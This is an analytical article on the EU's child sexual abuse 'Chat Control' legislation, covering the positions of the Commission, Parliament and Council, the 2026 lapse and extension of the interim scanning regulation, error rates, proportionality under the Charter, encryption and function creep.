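In November 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that kept compulsory detection orders, but only a court could issue them, for a limited time and as a last resort. Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* describes the targets as users already known for offences connected with this material. The governments did not agree on their text until 26 November 2025. It contained no detection orders and would instead make the companies' voluntary scanning permanent.

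| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a search | A court or independent authority | A court | The company |
| Whose messages | Everyone's on the service, or on part of it | Those of users already linked to abuse | Everyone's, if the company chooses |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Exempt | No duty to decrypt them |

Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, told MEPs in December 2025 that the governments' text disappointed him and that he preferred the Parliament's. He wanted authorities to be able to force an unwilling company to search, and only the Parliament's version still allows that. Privacy campaigners also prefer the Parliament's version, but because it would leave most people's messages unread.

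Each side has a good objection to the other's position. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026), who published leaked minutes of the governments' discussions, reports that the governments had "clear doubts" about whether targeted orders would be of practical use. If the police already have a suspect, they can demand the suspect's data from the company and examine it themselves. A search that starts from a suspect also can't find abusers nobody suspects, which is the main benefit of scanning by companies. The Parliament's supporters answer that the Council's version lets a company search the private messages of everybody in Europe without a court first considering whether it should.

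The "voluntary" scanning may also not be fully voluntary. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the writer Ken Macon, who argued that the Council's text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned. Some of that pressure would presumably have come from a scheme for sorting services by risk, but by June the Presidency, the country chairing the Council, planned to drop the scheme.

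### The Parliament says no, and the law comes back

With the permanent law unfinished, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to extend the interim regulation for another two years. The governments agreed in January. The Parliament voted on 11 March for an extension with a much narrower scope, and two rounds of talks that month failed. A spokesperson for Cyprus, which then held the Presidency, said most governments thought the Parliament's changes would have made the measure "ineffective", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail with legal vacuum expected*.

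On 26 March the Parliament rejected the extension of the interim regulation outright. Before the final vote, members had refused by a majority of one to let software assess material that nobody had yet identified, according to a post by Patrick Breyer that Tsai quotes. The regulation expired on 3 April.

In June Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, told heads of government that it was time to look for agreement at second reading. The Presidency then invited governments to adopt their own formal position, and acknowledged that this would be "without precedent" after the Parliament had rejected the proposal.

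The route mattered because a proposal is harder to reject at second reading. At first reading, a majority of MEPs voting can reject it. At second reading, the Council's text becomes law unless a majority of all the Parliament's members votes to reject or amend it, so an absent MEP in effect helps it pass. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) attributes the text's passage that summer to a political manoeuvre by Metsola. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the extension on 23 July. The new regulation runs to 3 April 2028 and covers only messages that are not end-to-end encrypted.

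All this is allowed under the EU treaties. But the Parliament refused a measure in March and ended up with it by July, and the negotiators who lost that dispute have been less trusting since.

### What the gap can and can't show

Companies therefore had no exemption from the confidentiality rules for almost four months. If they had all stopped scanning, the number of reports would have shown roughly how much detection depends on it. But Meister wrote in June that some of the large technology companies were still scanning, although this had been illegal since April at the latest. Reports are therefore unlikely to have fallen sharply in those months, and the absence of a fall would not show whether scanning matters. NCMEC also counts reports by calendar year and normally publishes its totals the following spring.

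An earlier gap is more useful as evidence. When the apps first came under the ePrivacy Directive in December 2020, Facebook switched off its scanning of private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. NCMEC said that its reports concerning the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. That is a large drop for what was mostly one company's decision, and it fits Facebook's share of reports at the time. But it is still a count of reports, with the same problems as the counts discussed in relation to Messenger's encryption. Nobody traced how many of the missing reports would have led investigators to a child.

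The 2026 gap weakens one of the governments' arguments. Their June note warned that the expiry was putting children's protection at risk, but the expiry changed little in practice for the companies that kept scanning. Smaller or more cautious companies may have behaved differently. The Commission's representative told governments in November that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching at scale across the EU, which suggests that the permission does affect some companies.

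### Error rates from 0.12% to 80%

Both sides quote error rates for scanning that differ by a factor of several hundred. Most of these figures are probably correct, but they are percentages of different totals.

The interim regulation requires companies and governments to report on the scanning. The Commission evaluated the results in 2023 and 2025, but the evaluations didn't settle much. In 2023 it wrote that the data were insufficient to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no indication that it was disproportionate. Companies had counted different units, and many governments had sent incomplete figures on victims and convictions. Opponents now cite the lack of a clear answer on proportionality in the Commission's own work, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026).

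The police figures come from countries that receive NCMEC's reports. According to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published in 2022, Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020, confirmed 852 as abuse material and found that 471 were not. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports in 2024 and judged 99,375 of them not criminally relevant. Opponents of scanning have long quoted the Swiss federal police, who put the share of irrelevant reports at about 80%.

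| Figure | Share of what | What it leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (Meta, 2024) | Presumably items its software flagged | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| 0.54% (Google, 2024) | 1,834 items flagged by hash matching in the EU | Mistakes that Google's reviewers shared |
| 13% (Yubo, 2024) | Flags for new CSAM and grooming together | One small service, and no separate figure for either |
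| 11% (Ireland, 2020) | NCMEC referrals the police found not to be abuse material | About two thirds of referrals, neither confirmed nor cleared |
| 48% (Germany, 2024) | NCMEC reports judged not criminally relevant | Reports from public posts and cloud storage as well as messages |
| About 80% (Switzerland) | Reports judged not criminally relevant | The same mixture |

One scanner can produce both 0.5% and 48% because the company can count a flag as correct when the police count the resulting report as irrelevant. For example, if software flags a photograph of a naked toddler on a beach, a reviewer at the company may confirm the flag under the company's rules. NCMEC then forwards the report to Germany, where an officer sees a holiday picture and closes the file.

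Irish police confirmed 20% of referrals and positively cleared 11%, so people who have read the data as showing 80% false alarms are mistaken. The German figure of 48% is a better guide to wasted police time, but it doesn't measure the scanning of private messages, because NCMEC's reports also come from services that the ePrivacy Directive never covered.

The law's opponents less often mention that more than 106,000 of the German reports in one year concerned apparent crimes. That was about half of the reports, and police would probably be pleased with that share from any other source of tips.

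For privacy, the most important denominator is everything the software examined, and none of these shares uses it. At the rate Microsoft reported for 2024, the software examines several hundred thousand innocent files for each illegal one, and an error rate cannot measure how serious that intrusion is.

From 1 February 2027, companies that use the interim rules must publish better figures, covering their number of hits, error rates and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog (Alexandersson, 2026). The Commission must present its overall evaluation in February 2028, two months before the regulation expires. The negotiators hope to make voluntary scanning permanent, or replace it, long before then.

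### Is it proportionate?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52, a law can limit these rights only if it leaves their essence intact, genuinely serves an aim such as fighting crime, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

The essence requirement is the greatest legal obstacle to scanning, because no benefit can outweigh it. In 2015, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. The Council's own lawyers, who gave a written opinion on the Commission's proposal in April 2023, consider untargeted scanning of communications unlawful. Meister reports that they also rejected the Presidency's spring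 2026 compromise, saying it still amounted to a general search of messages between people. They did not object to companies scanning what users post publicly.

The governments' lawyers rarely advise them so plainly against a law the governments want. Markéta Gregorová, the Czech Pirate MEP who negotiates for the Greens, says the Parliament won't change its position because a text that allows mass surveillance would not survive in court.

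One reply is that in the Schrems case the authorities could access the messages, whereas here the company runs the software and the authorities see only what it reports. Another is that comparing hashes reveals nothing about a picture that doesn't match. A third is that governments have duties to the child as well as to the user, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *K.U. v. Finland*.

The argument that scanning is voluntary is weaker than it seems. Only the company chooses, and it can do so only because a law has suspended its users' right to confidentiality. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, said in December that making mass surveillance without suspicion voluntary for providers does not make it compatible with the rule of law. The association would accept searches of private messages only for known material, on concrete suspicion against identified individuals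 and by order of a judge, with protection for what clients tell their lawyers, a position close to the Parliament's.

A court would probably treat the three kinds of search differently. Matching images against a list of known ones is much easier to defend than using software to interpret everyone's conversations. That may be why the negotiators have spent so much of the autumn arguing about which kinds to include.

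### Known material, new material and grooming

The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). The Presidency, by then held by Ireland, recorded afterwards that it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. The Presidency thought some of these governments might accept a few safeguards on voluntary scanning, such as requiring companies to submit search plans, reviewing searches afterwards, or aiming them at parts of a service and, where possible, at individual users. However, Alexandersson reports from the same note that these safeguards must not hinder or delay the scanning.

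A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows what governments wanted companies to be able to look for. At least nine wanted this to include known material, new material and grooming. Several wanted only known and new material, and some wanted only known material. France and Hungary said they would not accept a law that left out grooming. In June, Meister had listed Italy, Poland and Austria as critical of scanning by providers in any form.

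According to the Presidency, the Parliament wants searches to be limited to known material, aimed at specific users and approved beforehand. It has resisted general searches of private messages even for known images, which the technology detects with the fewest mistakes. Inaccuracy is not its main objection, so better classifiers would not change its position.

According to the anoni.net community, a coalition of child rights advocates asked in December 2025 for lasting rules that would let companies choose to look for all kinds of abuse, including grooming. Advocates have the clearest reason to want this full scope, because a law covering only known material would rule out the searches most likely to reach a child still in danger. Those searches are also the least accurate and the most intrusive, so neither side finds it easy to give way on them.

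Some of the cable's arguments for general scanning are weaker. Spain's representative said that civil society organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outside organisations could find them, the videos were presumably public. The example therefore supports scanning public posts, a part of the law that hardly anyone disputes and that the Council's lawyers see no problem with.

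*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that on 1 December nearly 600 security and privacy scientists published an open letter urging the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. It follows similar letters in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The signatories of the earlier letters made two main arguments: they doubted that software could check the messages of hundreds of millions of people with acceptable accuracy, and they held that scanning on devices defeats end-to-end encryption however a company builds it. The accuracy argument applies in full to detecting new material and grooming, but less to detecting known images. The encryption argument would matter little if the law left encrypted messages alone, as the permanent law seemed likely to do until this autumn.

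### How firmly encryption is protected

Meister reported in June that the institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, and concluded that client-side scanning had probably been dropped. According to the Council's note of 22 June, however, the agreement includes encrypted communications in the regulation's scope, but the regulation does not weaken or circumvent security measures, or oblige companies to decrypt data or create access to end-to-end encrypted data.

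Under either description, no authority could use a detection order to make Signal break its encryption. The effect on voluntary scanning could differ a good deal. A rule that nobody has to create access would not stop a company from choosing to do so, but an exclusion would, because without the exemption the confidentiality rules would still forbid the scan.

In the latest leaked text, from late November, the Irish Presidency proposes to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted communication from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on people's devices before they are encrypted. Companies would not be required to do this, and Apple's experience gives them little encouragement to try. But in the November cable, France had presented dropping plans to scan encrypted content as a concession to the Parliament, which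 has made the protection of encryption a condition for discussing detection at all. Withdrawing that concession a fortnight before the final round seems an odd way to reach a deal, unless the Presidency meant to use it in bargaining.

The Presidency had reached compromises with Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish conservative who leads for the Parliament, but the negotiators for the other political groups would not support them. According to the cable, the Presidency considered involving the groups' leaders instead, though it denies having contacted them. Another idea under discussion is to keep voluntary scanning and add detection orders broader than the Parliament's. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, called this ridiculous, arguing that combining mass surveillance with targeted measures is not a compromise between them.

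Germany's position is disputed within its government. In 2025 the government ruled out scanning messages without suspicion, but campaigners say the interior ministry has been supporting voluntary scanning of this kind in Brussels. On 1 December they asked the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, to stop it.

The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the final round of talks. The outcome was still not public by 5 December. If the talks on 8 December fail, the interim regulation stays in force until April 2028, which gives the governments that support it little reason to hurry.

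### Has the law widened from draft to draft?

Four and a half years of drafts are a fair test of the function creep argument, because anyone who wanted to add another target for scanning had plenty of chances. None of the three institutions' positions extends scanning to terrorism, drugs or copyright. Both the Parliament and the Council have dropped compulsory scanning of everyone on a service, the most drastic part of the original plan. Function creep, strictly defined, has not appeared in the drafts as critics predicted.

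In 2022, within months of the proposal, officials of Europol, the EU's police agency, told the Commission that other areas of crime would benefit from detection too, according to details of the meeting that the news site Balkan Insight published in 2023. The Commission's staff advised them to be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal was, and the idea was kept out during the lawmaking process.

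The drafts have grown in smaller ways:

- *Handbooks.* In May 2026 the negotiators provisionally agreed to count manuals on how to find, groom and abuse children as CSAM, according to the Council of the EU's note on that round. This takes the definition from pictures into text. It follows a separate criminal law directive, agreed on 22 June, which ECLAG (2026), the child protection coalition, welcomed as a landmark.
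- *Storage.* The Presidency's compromise on voluntary searches covers hosting services, such as cloud storage, as well as messages.
- *Phone networks.* SMS and ordinary calls stay outside, but the Commission would have to consider later whether to propose including them. Whether the law covers audio was still open in June.

All of these still concern child abuse, and the handbooks are hard to object to. The review clause for phone networks could lead more directly to a wider system, though any extension would need a new law and the debate that comes with it.

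Terrorism legislation has also influenced legislation on child abuse. The negotiators modelled the procedure for ordering companies to remove abuse images largely on the EU's 2021 law on terrorist content. This was sensible, but it also shows how readily European legislators reuse a procedure that already works. They could copy a detection order too, if the EU ever adopts one.

The interim regulation has expanded mainly by lasting longer. It was due to end in August 2024, then in April 2026, and now in April 2028, and the Council wants to make its central permission permanent. Legislators presented each extension as a stopgap until they could agree on a law, which they then failed to do. Repeated extensions can make an exception normal without anyone arguing that it should be.

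The permission has a legal limit that American companies don't face. A European company that searched private messages for anything other than child sexual abuse, without its users' consent, would still be breaking the confidentiality rules. How well this limit protects users depends on whether companies and regulators respect it. It is not very reassuring that large companies, believing their search was justified, continued it after the exemption expired on 3 April 2026.
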